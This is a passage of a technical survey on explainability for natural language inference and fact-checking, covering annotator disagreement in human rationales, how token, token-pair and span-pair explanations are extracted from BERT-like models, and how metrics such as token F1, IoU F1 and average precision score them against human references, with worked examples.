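In the published version of *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), Jiang and colleagues found 16 pairs, about 13%, in which annotators chose the same label for clearly different reasons. For example, the speaker in one premise is sick of winter, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer". One annotator saw a contradiction because the premise is about winter, not summer. Another inferred that someone who hates winter for its dead foliage must love summer. The study also found six responses,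 on three of the pairs, from annotators who had misread the sentences.

*VariErr NLI* (2024) tried to separate annotation error from reasonable variation. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs and wrote 1,933 explanations, then judged their own explanations and one another's. They confirmed 89% of their own. Alpha for the labels rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after self-review and to 0.69 after peer review. Even then, pairs kept an average of 1.28 labels, so some variation remained. The rise after self-review is good evidence of error, since annotators were withdrawing their own answers. The further rise after peer review is weaker evidence, because discarding what colleagues reject raises agreement even if some of those readings were reasonable. The study covers labels, and highlights may contain a different share of errors.

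The SpanEx guidelines told annotators to mark all possible links of a span, not just enough to justify the label, which counts against reading every difference between annotators as an alternative reason. If only one of three annotators made a link, either that person was wrong to make it or the other two overlooked it. In e-SNLI, by contrast, a worker who marked one of two contradictions had followed the instructions, so differences between workers are more likely to reflect separate valid reasons.

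### Merging annotators into one reference

Scoring usually requires a single reference, and how researchers build it depends on how they interpret disagreement. If marks made by only one annotator are mostly mistakes, a majority vote removes them. DeYoung and colleagues use a majority vote to measure agreement on e-SNLI. Under exact matching, keeping only the SpanEx links that at least two annotators made would discard 52% of the high-level links and 54% of the low-level links on SNLI, and 47% and 61% on FEVER. Many of the discarded high-level links would differ from another annotator's link only in where the spans begin or end.

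Majority voting can also remove good reasons. Suppose one annotator marks only "women" and "men", another marks only "running" and "walking", and a third marks both sentences in full. The majority vote then contains those four words, although no annotator chose that set. Without the third annotator's marks, no word would have two votes and the reference would be empty.

If marks made by only one annotator are mostly valid, researchers can take the union of all annotators' marks. The union also keeps mistakes, and it makes the reference longer, so randomly chosen words match it more often. With linked spans, it also creates near-duplicates. If one annotator links "Two women" with "Two men" and another links "women" with "men", the union contains both links, and a method has to return both for full recall. Pooling the tokens, as Sun and colleagues do with human pairs for their token-level comparison,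 reduces the difference between the two annotations to one word in each sentence.

A third option is to leave the annotations separate. Wu and colleagues score a system against each of their three annotators and average the results. This avoids creating a combined rationale that no annotator produced, but it penalises a method for giving one valid reason when annotators chose different ones. Taking the best match instead of the average would remove that penalty, but would also reward a method for repeating one annotator's mistake.

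The right rule for scoring a method against several annotators probably depends on the label. One opposed pair of phrases is enough for a contradiction, so a method that finds the pair one annotator marked has found a complete reason, and it is sensible to score the method against the annotator it matches best. An entailment depends on every phrase of the hypothesis. If an annotator marks only some of those phrases, the reason is incomplete, and the union of all the annotators' rationales comes closer to a full justification.

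## How tokens, token pairs and span pairs are extracted from a model

A classifier's highlights depend on both the model and the method used to extract them. Sun and colleagues use nine extraction methods, one for each combination of three techniques (Shapley values, attention weights and integrated gradients) and three units of explanation (tokens, token pairs and span pairs). Each technique scores single tokens and has a variant that scores pairs of tokens, one from each text. A clustering algorithm then turns the pair scores into pairs of spans. All nine methods are applied to a trained model without changing it.

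### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are tokens, and the winnings are the model's output for the label it predicted. The method hides some of the tokens, for instance by substituting a neutral value, and measures how much the output changes when one of them returns. The change depends on which other tokens are visible, so the method averages over every subset of them:

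φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ], summed over all sets S of tokens that exclude i

n is the number of tokens, and f(S) is the output when only the tokens in S are visible. The first bracket is the probability that the tokens before i are exactly those in S when the tokens are added in random order, so φ(i) is the average change in the output when token i is added.

In the running example, "Two women are running" contradicts "Two men are walking". If only "women" and "men" can be hidden, the model's probability of contradiction might be 0.3 with both hidden, 0.3 with only "women" visible, 0.4 with only "men" visible, and 0.9 with both visible (invented figures). "Women" adds nothing if revealed first and 0.5 if revealed second, so its value is the average, 0.25. "Men" adds 0.1 or 0.6, so its value is 0.35. The two values add up to the whole rise of 0.6, but they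 don't show that most of the rise requires both words.

Masoomi, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions*, extend the method to pairs. Their bivariate Shapley value scores token i given token j. It uses the same formula but includes only the sets S that contain j:

φ(i | j) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ], summed over all sets S that contain j and exclude i

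In the example, "women" given "men" scores half of 0.5, or 0.25, and "men" given "women" scores half of 0.6, or 0.30. Masoomi and colleagues consider this asymmetry informative. In a model's prediction for the film review "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful", they found that "surprisingly" had no influence once "worst" was present, but "worst" kept its influence when "surprisingly" was present. Sun and colleagues average the two directions to get one score per pair, which loses this information.

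Two words can form a high-scoring pair even if they influence the prediction independently. If token i has the same effect whatever else is visible, φ(i | j) is half of that effect, because j comes before i in half of all orderings. Words that duplicate each other get a low score, as "awful" and "worst" did in the review, because once one is visible, the other adds little.

The main practical drawback is the amount of computation required. An input of eight tokens has 256 subsets, and one of 40 tokens has more than a trillion. Sun and colleagues use an approximation, Kernel SHAP, which fits a weighted linear model to the outputs for a sample of subsets. Even so, they explained only 4,000 examples from each of the training, validation and test sets because of the computation required. This was also a major reason they chose two small models, BERT-base and BART-base.

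### Attention weights

Both models are Transformers, a type of neural network in which each layer contains several attention heads. For every token, a head computes a set of weights that sum to one and determine how much information the token takes from each token in the input. The model computes these weights whenever it runs, so extracting them takes almost no extra computation.

BERT adds a marker at the start of the input and predicts the label from the marker's final vector. As a token's importance, Sun and colleagues therefore take the attention weight between that token and the first position. The score for a pair of tokens p and q is the average of the weights in the two directions:

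a(p, q) = ½ (A(p, q) + A(q, p))

A(p, q) is the weight that p gives to q. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to language models with 9 to 14 billion parameters. Extracting span pairs and labelling how the spans relate took about two seconds per claim on one GPU.

These scores come from a single head in the last layer. Ray Choudhury and colleagues decided against averaging the heads because different heads capture different relations between words. They choose the head in one of two ways. The first cuts the marker's final vector c into equal segments, one for each head, and rates head j by

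r(j) = Σ sign(c(j, i)) · w(j, i), summed over the positions i in segment j

where w contains the classifier's weights for the predicted label. The head with the highest rating can differ from one input to the next. The second way trains a new classifier on a weighted sum of the segments, with the rest of the model frozen, and picks the segment with the largest learned weight. This gives one head for all inputs.

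Neither way of choosing a head is very reliable. The first uses only the sign of each value in c, so a tiny value counts as much as a large one. Both also assume that each segment of the vector belongs to one head, but in a standard Transformer further layers mix the heads' outputs before producing the final vector, so the selected head may not be the one that mattered most. Even a well-chosen head omits what the other heads and the lower layers contributed. By the last layer, the vector at "women" also carries information from the surrounding words, so a large weight between "women" and "men" may also reflect other words.

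### Integrated gradients

A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient measures how much the output would change if those numbers changed slightly. Once a model is nearly certain of its answer, small changes may have almost no effect, even for a decisive word. Integrated gradients avoids this by adding up the gradients along a path from a neutral baseline, such as a row of padding symbols, to the real input:

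IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x(i) dα

Here x(i) is the embedding of token i, x′(i) is its baseline, and α moves from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The dot product combines the embedding's components into one score. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, report the concern that when the technique is used on text, the points along the path are blends of embeddings that correspond to no actual word.

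The version for pairs changes the attention weights instead of the embeddings. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) introduced the idea of scaling all the model's attention weights up from zero to their real values and adding up the gradients along the way. Ye and colleagues object that a higher layer's attention weights depend on the layers below, so setting all of them at once may distort the gradients. Their layer-wise attention attribution, which Sun and colleagues use, scales one layer at a time:

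Attr(Aₗ) = Aₗ ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂fₗ(αAₗ) / ∂Aₗ dα

Aₗ contains the attention weights of layer l, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and fₗ is the output when only that layer's weights are altered and the model computes the rest as usual. Ye and colleagues then add the results across heads and layers to get one score for each pair of tokens. This avoids choosing a head and gives a low score to a strong attention link that hardly affects the prediction.

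In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, a model correctly answered "yes" when asked whether two films were both documentaries. Integrated gradients highlighted the word "documentary" in both films' descriptions, as though the model had compared them. But the answer stayed "yes" when the researchers replaced one or both words with "romance". The layer-wise method gave most importance to links with the question. Its explanation looked less sensible but was a better guide to what the model would do.

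### From token pairs to span pairs

Scoring every possible pair of spans directly would be slow. Ten tokens of claim and 30 tokens of evidence contain 55 and 465 possible spans, which makes 25,575 pairs. Ray Choudhury and colleagues build span pairs from the token-pair scores instead:

1. Each token becomes a node in a graph, with links only between tokens from different texts.
2. The score of each token pair becomes the weight of its link.
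3. The Louvain algorithm divides the nodes into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them.
4. Neighbouring tokens from the same text and group form a span.
5. Spans from one text are paired with spans from the other, and each pair gets a score.

Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, designed the Louvain algorithm for much larger graphs, such as the calls among 2.6 million customers of a Belgian phone company. It searches for a grouping with high modularity:

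Q = (1/2m) Σ [ A(i, j) − k(i) k(j) / 2m ], summed over all i and j in the same group

A(i, j) is now the weight of the link between nodes i and j, k(i) is the total weight of the links at node i, and m is the total weight of all links. Q is the share of the weight that lies inside groups, minus the share expected there if the links were random but every node kept its total link weight.

The table gives invented weights for the running example, with the premise in the rows and the hypothesis in the columns. For simplicity, the links here have no direction, but Ray Choudhury and colleagues use a version of modularity for directed graphs.

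| | Two | men | are | walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two** | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **women** | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **are** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **running** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The algorithm starts with every token in its own group. It takes the tokens in turn and moves each to the neighbouring group that raises modularity most, until no move raises it further. Here, this first pass produces four groups, with a modularity of 0.24: "Two" with "Two", "women" with "men", "are" with "are", and "running" with "walking".

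The algorithm then treats each group as a single node and repeats the process. The "Two" group joins "women" and "men", and the "are" group joins "running" and "walking". The two groups now contain 20 of the total weight of 24, a share of 0.83. The share expected by chance is 0.50, so modularity is 0.33. Merging the two remaining groups would reduce modularity to zero, so the algorithm stops.

In the first group, "Two" and "women" are adjacent in the premise, and "Two" and "men" are adjacent in the hypothesis, so they form the span pair "Two women" and "Two men". The second group forms the span pair "are running" and "are walking".

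A group's words from one text may not be adjacent. If a group contained "Two" and "running" but neither of the words between them, the premise would contribute two separate spans. Ray Choudhury and colleagues pair every span from one text with every span from the other, while Sun and colleagues describe one pair per group. Standard modularity also assumes that weights are zero or positive, but Shapley values and attention attributions can be negative, so they need some adjustment before clustering.

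### Long spans and the scoring rule

Ray Choudhury and colleagues score a span pair by summing the weights of all the links between its two spans. Sun and colleagues describe their score as an average over the token pairs, but their formula divides the sum by the number of tokens in the two spans together. The formula that Sun, Warren and colleagues give divides by the number of tokens in one span. These rules can rank the same candidates differently, as two candidates from the invented matrix show:

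| Rule | "women" with "men" | "Two women" with "Two men" |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weights | 4 | 10 |
| Average over token pairs | 4 | 2.5 |
| Sum divided by tokens in both spans | 2 | 2.5 |
| Sum divided by tokens in one span | 4 | 5 |

Only the true average ranks the shorter pair first. The difference grows with span length. Two six-token spans have 36 token pairs between them, so if all the weights were equal, a sum would score the span pair 36 times as high as a single token pair. Sun and colleagues' formula would score it six times as high, and a true average would score it the same.

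A sum therefore favours long spans even when their words are only weakly linked. An average removes that advantage, but it lowers the score of a natural phrase that contains unimportant words such as "are". The choice affects agreement with human rationales because the top-ranked pairs count most. Summing should bring the ranking closer to the long, high-level spans in SpanEx, and averaging closer to the low-level ones.

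### Where the spans go wrong

The procedure does not check that a span is a meaningful phrase. The clustering uses only the weights, and the joining step uses only the positions of the words. Some of the top-ranked pairs that Ray Choudhury and colleagues extracted on SNLI are convincing, such as "One tan girl" with "a boy" for a contradiction, but others are not, such as "feeling" with "is" or "while" with "watches".

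Such failures also occur with larger models. Sun, Warren and colleagues manually checked 150 extracted span pairs from a dataset of health claims. In 35 of them, at least one span was incomplete, such as "D" for "vitamin D", or too vague to mean much, such as "is not". Sun suggests in the thesis that such fragments may leave out context that people consider important.

Spans can also become too long. Blondel and colleagues discuss the resolution limit, a known weakness of modularity that causes small groups to merge when the surrounding graph is large. Suppose the eight words of the running example were part of a longer pair of texts, with the same links among themselves and none to other words. Once the total weight of all links exceeded 72, three times the present total, merging the two groups would increase modularity. The only span pair from these words would then be "Two women are running"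 with "Two men are walking", which would not show where the contradiction lies. This is probably a greater risk on FEVER, where the evidence is usually longer than SNLI's captions.

Blondel and colleagues point out that the earlier passes of their algorithm preserve smaller groups. In a test graph of 30 tightly linked clusters, the first pass kept all 30 separate and the second merged them in pairs. Ray Choudhury and colleagues list as a limitation that their method doesn't produce separate high-level and low-level explanations. Keeping the groups from each pass might be one way to produce them. In the worked example, the first pass links "women" with "men" and "running" with "walking", as SpanEx's low-level annotation does, and the second finds the high-level phrases.

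The result can also depend on the order in which the algorithm visits the tokens. Blondel and colleagues found in preliminary tests that this order had little effect on the modularity reached, but two groupings with similar modularity can still produce different spans.

Even with good boundaries, an extracted span pair lacks the relation type that SpanEx's annotators recorded. The method can link "women" with "men" but doesn't show whether the model treated them as opposites or as two words for people. Sun, Warren and colleagues use a second model, GPT-4o, to label each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. Its labels were correct for 129 of the 150 pairs they checked. In 12 of the 21 errors, it labelled an agreeing pair as unrelated, typically because one of the spans was incomplete. The labels reflect GPT-4o's reading of the text, which may differ from how the explained model used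 the two spans.

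## How overlap is turned into a score

Some researchers compare a method's ranked list with an unranked human rationale by keeping only the top of the list and measuring its overlap with the rationale. Others score the order of the list. Different formulas sometimes share a name. A list in random order can score anywhere from nearly 0 to 1, depending on how many items it contains and how many of them are correct.

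### Precision, recall and token F1

Let A be the set of tokens that an explanation highlights and B the set that the annotator marked. Precision and recall are then:

precision = |A ∩ B| / |A|

recall = |A ∩ B| / |B|

Token F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2 |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, which limits how much a method can gain by highlighting everything. In the running example, "Two women are running" contradicts "Two men are walking". If the annotator marked only "women" and "men", an explanation that highlights all eight words has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1. Their ordinary average is 0.63, but their harmonic mean, F1, is 0.40.

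DeYoung and colleagues point out that recall directly tests whether an explanation is complete only when annotators have marked all the evidence. Otherwise, recall is a noisy test of completeness.

There are also two ways to compute one F1 for a whole dataset, and ferret, a software library for evaluating explanations, implements both. Macro-averaging computes F1 for each example and takes the mean. Micro-averaging adds up the token counts of all the examples and then computes F1, so examples with long rationales have more influence. Suppose one explanation highlights exactly the two words of a two-word rationale, and another highlights ten words, two of which are in a ten-word rationale. Their F1 scores are 1 and 0.2. The macro-average is 0.60 and the micro-average is 0.33.

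If a method returns only importance scores, researchers must decide how many tokens count as highlighted. Brinner and Zarrieß have done this in different ways. In *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, they train a separate regression model to predict the best percentage of words to keep. In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, they average F1 over 19 cut-offs, from the top 5% of tokens to the top 95%. They also report a version that keeps exactly as many tokens as the annotator marked. A and B then have the same size, so precision, recall and F1 are equal. This version takes the rationale's length from the reference, which wouldn't be available for a new prediction, but it prevents differences in length from affecting the comparison between methods.

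### Three meanings of IoU F1

Token F1 does not depend on whether the highlighted words form the same phrases as the annotator's. DeYoung and colleagues consider counting only exact phrase matches too harsh, since an extra token prevents a match but usually doesn't change the meaning. They allow partial matches by computing the intersection over union (IoU) of two spans. A highlighted span counts as a match if its IoU with any of the annotator's spans is above 0.5. They compute an F1 score from these matches, usually called IoU F1.

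*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* applies the threshold from the other direction, counting an annotator's span as found if some predicted span has an IoU above 0.5 with it. The direction makes no difference as long as the spans within each set don't overlap. If two spans have an IoU above 0.5, the tokens they share make up more than half of each, and no span can share more than half of its tokens with each of two separate spans, so every span has at most one match. *A sharper definition of alignment for Panoptic Quality* discusses the same rule for matching segments, which it attributes to Kirillov and colleagues. This is no longer guaranteed if researchers merge the spans of several annotators. If the merged reference contains both "two young women" and "young women", a method that highlights "two young women" matches both.

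The threshold tolerates more extra words than missing ones. A highlight that omits d words from a reference span of L words has an IoU of (L − d)/L, which is above 0.5 only if d is less than half of L. A highlight that covers the whole span and adds d words has an IoU of L/(L + d), which is above 0.5 whenever d is less than L. A highlight can therefore miss two words of a six-word span or add five and still match, but a one-word span must be matched exactly. As a result, partial credit makes little difference for the short highlights in e-SNLI and matters much more for SpanEx's high-level spans.

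*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* uses the name IoU F1 for a score without a threshold. Precision is the average, over all predicted spans, of each span's highest IoU with any of the annotator's spans. Recall is the average, over all the annotator's spans, of each span's highest IoU with any predicted span. F1 combines the two as usual. Brinner and Zarrieß again average the result over 19 cut-offs and report a second version in which the number of selected tokens matches the reference. The choice of version affects even the scores of random highlights, which on a dataset of film reviews were 0.061 averaged over the cut-offs but 0.002 with the matched number, probably because the high cut-offs keep most of the text and so produce long spans that overlap with the annotator's.

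A third definition appears in the appendix to a study of hate speech detection. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, compute the IoU of the two sets of tokens, without dividing them into spans, and define IoU F1 as 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU). For any single example, this equals token F1. The sum |A| + |B| counts the shared tokens twice, so it equals |A ∪ B| + |A ∩ B|, and therefore

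F1 = 2 |A ∩ B| / (|A ∪ B| + |A ∩ B|) = 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU)

The last step divides the top and bottom of the fraction by |A ∪ B|.

The three definitions can give different results for the same highlights. Suppose an annotator marked "Two women" in the premise and "Two men" in the hypothesis, and a method highlights "women" and "Two men are". The first highlight has an IoU of exactly 0.5 with the annotator's span, so it fails the threshold. The second has an IoU of 0.67 and passes. Three of the four highlighted tokens are among the four the annotator marked.

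| Definition of IoU F1 | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of spans with an IoU above 0.5 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| Average of the best overlaps | (0.50 + 0.67) / 2 | (0.50 + 0.67) / 2 | 0.58 |
| 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU) for all tokens | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |

A published "IoU F1" is hard to interpret without its formula, and the printed formula may not be the one used to calculate the scores. Muscato and colleagues give a formula in their appendix but describe a 50% threshold in their main text. Their main results show a lower IoU F1 than token F1 for every model. If they had applied the appendix formula to each example, the two scores would be identical, so they probably used the threshold.

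The identity holds for each example but not for averages. IoU and token F1 always rank two explanations of the same example in the same order, but their means can rank two methods in opposite orders. Suppose one method has IoUs of 1 and 0 on two examples, and another has 0.4 on both. The first has the higher mean IoU (0.50 against 0.40), but the second has the higher mean F1 (0.57 against 0.50).

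### Average precision

Average precision (AP) scores a ranked list without a fixed cut-off. It comes from research on search engines, where the items are documents and the correct ones are those relevant to a query. Aslam, Yilmaz and Pavlu (2004), in *Expected Average Precision*, define it as the sum of the precisions at the relevant documents, divided by the number of relevant documents. For a list of n items, of which R are correct:

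AP = (1/R) Σ P(i) · c(i), summed over the ranks i from 1 to n

P(i) is the precision of the top i items, and c(i) is 1 if item i is correct and 0 otherwise. Sun and colleagues write the same quantity in terms of recall:

AP = Σ (recall(i) − recall(i − 1)) · P(i)

The two formulas agree because recall rises by 1/R at each correct item and doesn't change at the others. Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of AP over all examples in a dataset. AP equals the area under a curve that plots precision against recall, so it is closely related to the "area under the precision-recall curve" that DeYoung and colleagues report for methods that return scores.

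Suppose the annotator marked "women", "men", "running" and "walking". One method ranks the words in the order "women", "men", "Two", "are", "running", "walking", then the other "Two" and "are". The correct words are at ranks 1, 2, 5 and 6, where the precisions are 1, 1, 3/5 and 4/6, so AP is 0.82. A second method gives the same ranking except that it puts the first "Two" and "are" ahead of "women" and "men". Its correct words are at ranks 3 to 6, so its AP is 0.53. Token F1 for the top four words is 0.50 in both cases because it does not depend on the order of those words.

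Even the worst ranking of a short list has an average precision (AP) well above zero. If a list has eight words and the four correct ones come last, AP is 0.37.

Those figures assume that the list includes every word. If it stops early, each correct word it omits adds nothing to the sum but is still counted in R. A list containing only "women" and "men" would have an AP of 0.50, although both words are correct. Some researchers avoid this by changing the divisor. *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings* (Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk, 2025), a study of recommendation systems, divides by R or the length of the list, whichever is smaller, which would give the two-word list a score of 1. Under Sun and colleagues' formula, a list can score 1 only if it contains the whole reference.

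### Equal numbers of tokens

Sun and colleagues use average precision (AP) for all three kinds of explanation. At the interaction level, they score a ranked list of pairs. At the token level, they go through the pairs in ranked order, add each pair's tokens to a set, and compute precision and recall after each addition.

To compare equal numbers of tokens from each kind of explanation, they take the cut-offs from the span pairs. For each example x and each k, they count the different tokens in the k highest-ranked span pairs:

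θ(x, k) = number of different tokens in the top k span pairs for x

They then take enough of the highest-ranked tokens, or token pairs, to match the number of tokens in the top span pairs. In the running example, the first span pair might be "Two women" with "Two men", and the second "are running" with "are walking", which gives cut-offs of four and eight tokens. A token explanation contributes its top four words at the first cut-off and all eight at the second.

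Equal numbers are not always possible for token pairs. Each pair adds two tokens to the set, or fewer if an earlier pair already contains one of them. If the top span pair has three tokens and the first two token pairs have no token in common, the set grows directly from two tokens to four. The equations require exact equality and don't specify what to do in such cases.

The common cut-offs also remove some of what AP measures. Tokens that enter the set together share one precision value, so a method gets no credit for ordering them well. The two rankings that scored 0.82 and 0.53 both have "women", "men", "Two" and "are" in their first four places. With cut-offs at four and eight tokens, both rankings have a precision of 0.50 at each cut-off and therefore an AP of 0.50.

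Sun and colleagues write that the reference aggregates tokens from the human token pairs and span pairs. This could mean a single pool for every kind of explanation, or separate pools, with token pairs scored against tokens from human token pairs and span pairs against tokens from human span pairs. With separate pools, span pairs would have an easier target, because human span pairs contain more tokens, and the token-level scores of the two kinds of explanation would not be comparable.

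Each kind of explanation also has a random baseline, made up of randomly chosen tokens, token pairs or span pairs. The number chosen matches the average number of tokens per example in the span-pair explanations.

### The running example at both levels

The table shows AP for four explanations of the running example. The first is identical to the low-level reference, and the third is identical to the high-level one. For simplicity, each list contains only the two pairs shown, and the cut-offs come after each pair instead of at equal numbers of tokens. A pair also counts as correct only if it matches a human pair exactly.

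| Pairs in ranked order | Low-level, by token | Low-level, by pair | High-level, by token | High-level, by pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "women" with "men"; "running" with "walking" | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "women" with "walking"; "running" with "men" | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "Two women" with "Two men"; "are running" with "are walking" | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "women" with "Two men"; "are running" with "are walking" | 0.62 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.25 |

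Both links in the second explanation are wrong, but its pair-level score is 0 only because the list stops after two pairs. If the list included all 16 possible token pairs, with the correct two at ranks 3 and 4, its AP would be 0.42. Pair-level scores therefore depend on the length of the list a method returns. Clustering usually returns few span pairs, so a human pair that it misses adds nothing to its score.

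The fourth explanation is the same as the third except that it omits "Two" before "women". Against the high-level reference, this boundary error makes the whole first pair wrong. The second pair is correct, but it is at rank 2, where precision is 0.50, and it is only one of two human pairs, so AP falls from 1 to 0.25. The same error lowers the token-level score by only 0.12. Against the low-level reference, the omission raises the token-level score from 0.50 to 0.62, because "Two" is not in that reference.

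Ray Choudhury and colleagues compared annotators using a relaxed match, which requires only one shared token on each side. Under this rule, the fourth explanation would score 1 by pair. But the rule would be too loose for scoring machine explanations, because a method could pair the whole premise with the whole hypothesis and match every human pair with that single pair. Requiring an IoU above 0.5 on each side would prevent this, but it would still reject "women" as a match for "Two women", since their IoU is exactly 0.5.

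When the reference is the two high-level pairs, every complete ranking of the eight words gets the same token-level score. The pairs include every word of both sentences, so every word counts as correct, precision is 1 at every rank, and AP is 1. A method that ranked "are" and "Two" first would score as well as one that ranked "women" and "men" first. Longer sentences usually contain some words outside the human pairs, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it when the reference covers most of the text.

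### What a random ranking scores

The expected average precision (AP) of a randomly ordered list shows how much of a score is due to chance. It depends only on the number of items, n, and the number of correct items, R. The derivation follows a proof by Manzhos and colleagues, applied to a complete list.

The item at rank i is correct with probability R/n. If it is, the i − 1 items above it are a random draw from the other n − 1 items, of which R − 1 are correct. On average, (i − 1)(R − 1)/(n − 1) of them are correct. Adding the item at rank i itself and dividing by i gives the expected precision there:

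(1/i) · [1 + (i − 1)(R − 1)/(n − 1)]

To get the expected AP, multiply this by R/n, add up all the ranks and divide by R:

E[AP] = (1/n) Σ (1/i) · [1 + (i − 1)(R − 1)/(n − 1)], summed over i from 1 to n

Write H_n for the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. The terms 1/i add up to H_n, and the terms (i − 1)/i add up to n − H_n, so

E[AP] = (1/n) · [H_n + (R − 1)(n − H_n)/(n − 1)]

Resta (2012), in *On the Expected Average Precision of the Random Ranker*, derived a closed-form expression for the expected average precision of a random ranking. Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, calculated it with a short program and checked the result by hand for five documents, two of them relevant. The average over all ten possible orders is 0.593, which matches the formula.

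The expected AP of a random ranking is higher than R/n, the share of correct items, unless every item is correct. Bestgen was correcting the common assumption that the two are equal. The difference becomes negligible in long lists and was below 0.01 in all of Bestgen's tests with at least 600 documents, but sentence pairs have far fewer tokens than that. The table gives the values for the running example and for a longer, invented one. The longer one has a claim of 10 tokens, evidence of 30 tokens, and five human links between single words, with no word in more than one link.

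| Items in the list | n | R | Share correct | Expected AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example: tokens, low-level reference | 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Running example: token pairs, low-level reference | 16 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Running example: tokens, high-level reference | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Running example: all possible span pairs, high-level reference | 100 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Longer example: tokens | 40 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
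| Longer example: token pairs | 300 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

With the same human links, a random ranking scores more than twice as high by token as by pair in the running example, and about nine times as high in the longer example. The gap grows with text length because the number of possible pairs is the product of the two texts' lengths, while the number of tokens is their sum.

The value for span pairs assumes exact matching and a random order of all 100 possible pairs. Sun and colleagues report a random baseline of about 34% for span pairs on SNLI, where most sentences are longer than four words and so have many more possible span pairs. Exact matching with pairs drawn from all the possible ones could hardly produce a baseline that high, so they probably either gave partial matches some credit or drew the random pairs from a much smaller set.

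The formula also applies only when items enter the list one at a time. If random tokens enter the running example in two blocks of four, as they do with cut-offs taken from the span pairs, the expected AP against the low-level reference is 0.54 instead of 0.62. Without common cut-offs, single-token explanations would therefore have an advantage over span pairs even if they were no better.

AP on a single example varies widely around its expected value. For two correct pairs among 16, AP has a standard deviation of 0.18 over the 120 possible placements, so a score of 0.40 on one example is unremarkable. Over 3,865 examples like this one, as many as SpanEx has from SNLI, the standard deviation of the mean would be about 0.003. A MAP one percentage point above the random baseline can therefore be a real difference, although a small one.

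One way to allow for the different baselines is to rescale each score in the same way as kappa, so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect ranking stays at 1:

(AP − E[AP]) / (1 − E[AP])

In the running example, rescaling changes the token-level score from 0.70 to 0.20 and the pair-level score from 0.40 to 0.18. The raw scores are far apart, but both rankings are about equally far above chance. Against the high-level reference, every ranking is perfect at the token level, so the denominator is zero and the rescaled score is undefined, as it should be.

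Raw scores at the two levels are therefore not directly comparable. Sun and colleagues compare them in an appendix. They note that token-level scores are much higher than interaction-level scores and conclude that pairing important tokens or spans plausibly remains difficult. That may well be true, but random lists would show a gap in the same direction, so the size of the gap does not measure how often the methods make wrong links.

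## Agreement scores measured on SNLI and FEVER

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) used mean average precision (MAP) to compare single-token explanations with e-SNLI's highlights, three years before SpanEx supplied human pairs. The researchers explained three kinds of neural network: BERT; a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short patterns of neighbouring words; and an LSTM, which reads the words in sequence. They trained five copies of each and averaged the results. The test examples averaged 27.4 tokens, of which annotators had highlighted 5.3.

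The table gives some of their scores, in percent. Occlusion hides one token at a time and measures the change in the output. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one example. The gradient methods produce a number for each component of a token's embedding, and the researcher must reduce these numbers to a single score for the token.

| Technique | BERT | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
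| Input × gradient, vector length | 62.4 | 58.0 | 51.1 |
| Gradient alone, vector length | 61.5 | 60.0 | 50.2 |
| Occlusion | 53.7 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| Shapley values | 51.1 | 47.1 | 39.6 |
| LIME | 46.5 | 46.6 | 42.9 |
| Input × gradient, average | 35.6 | 43.5 | 36.4 |
| Random scores | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 |

The first and sixth rows use the same gradients. Taking the length of the vector ignores the signs of its components, while averaging lets positive and negative components cancel. For BERT, this choice changes the score by 27 points, more than the gap between the best technique and LIME.

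BERT was the most accurate of the three networks and mostly agreed best with annotators, which Atanasova and colleagues take as a sign that accuracy and agreement go together. But the LSTM was more accurate than the CNN and agreed less. The LSTM's gradients scored 41 with untrained weights and 50 after training, so more than half of its margin over random scores came from its architecture. Untrained BERT agreed with annotators less than random scores did.

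Atanasova and colleagues ran the same test on tweets and film reviews. BERT's best score was 77.4 on the tweets, 62.4 on e-SNLI and 19.3 on the reviews. Random scoring got 57.3, 29.7 and 7.9. On a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect ranking is 1, the tweets and e-SNLI both come out at 0.47, and the reviews at 0.12. The tweets' 15-point lead over e-SNLI is therefore due to their higher chance score, which is high because annotators had marked about half the words in each tweet.

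### Three units of explanation compared

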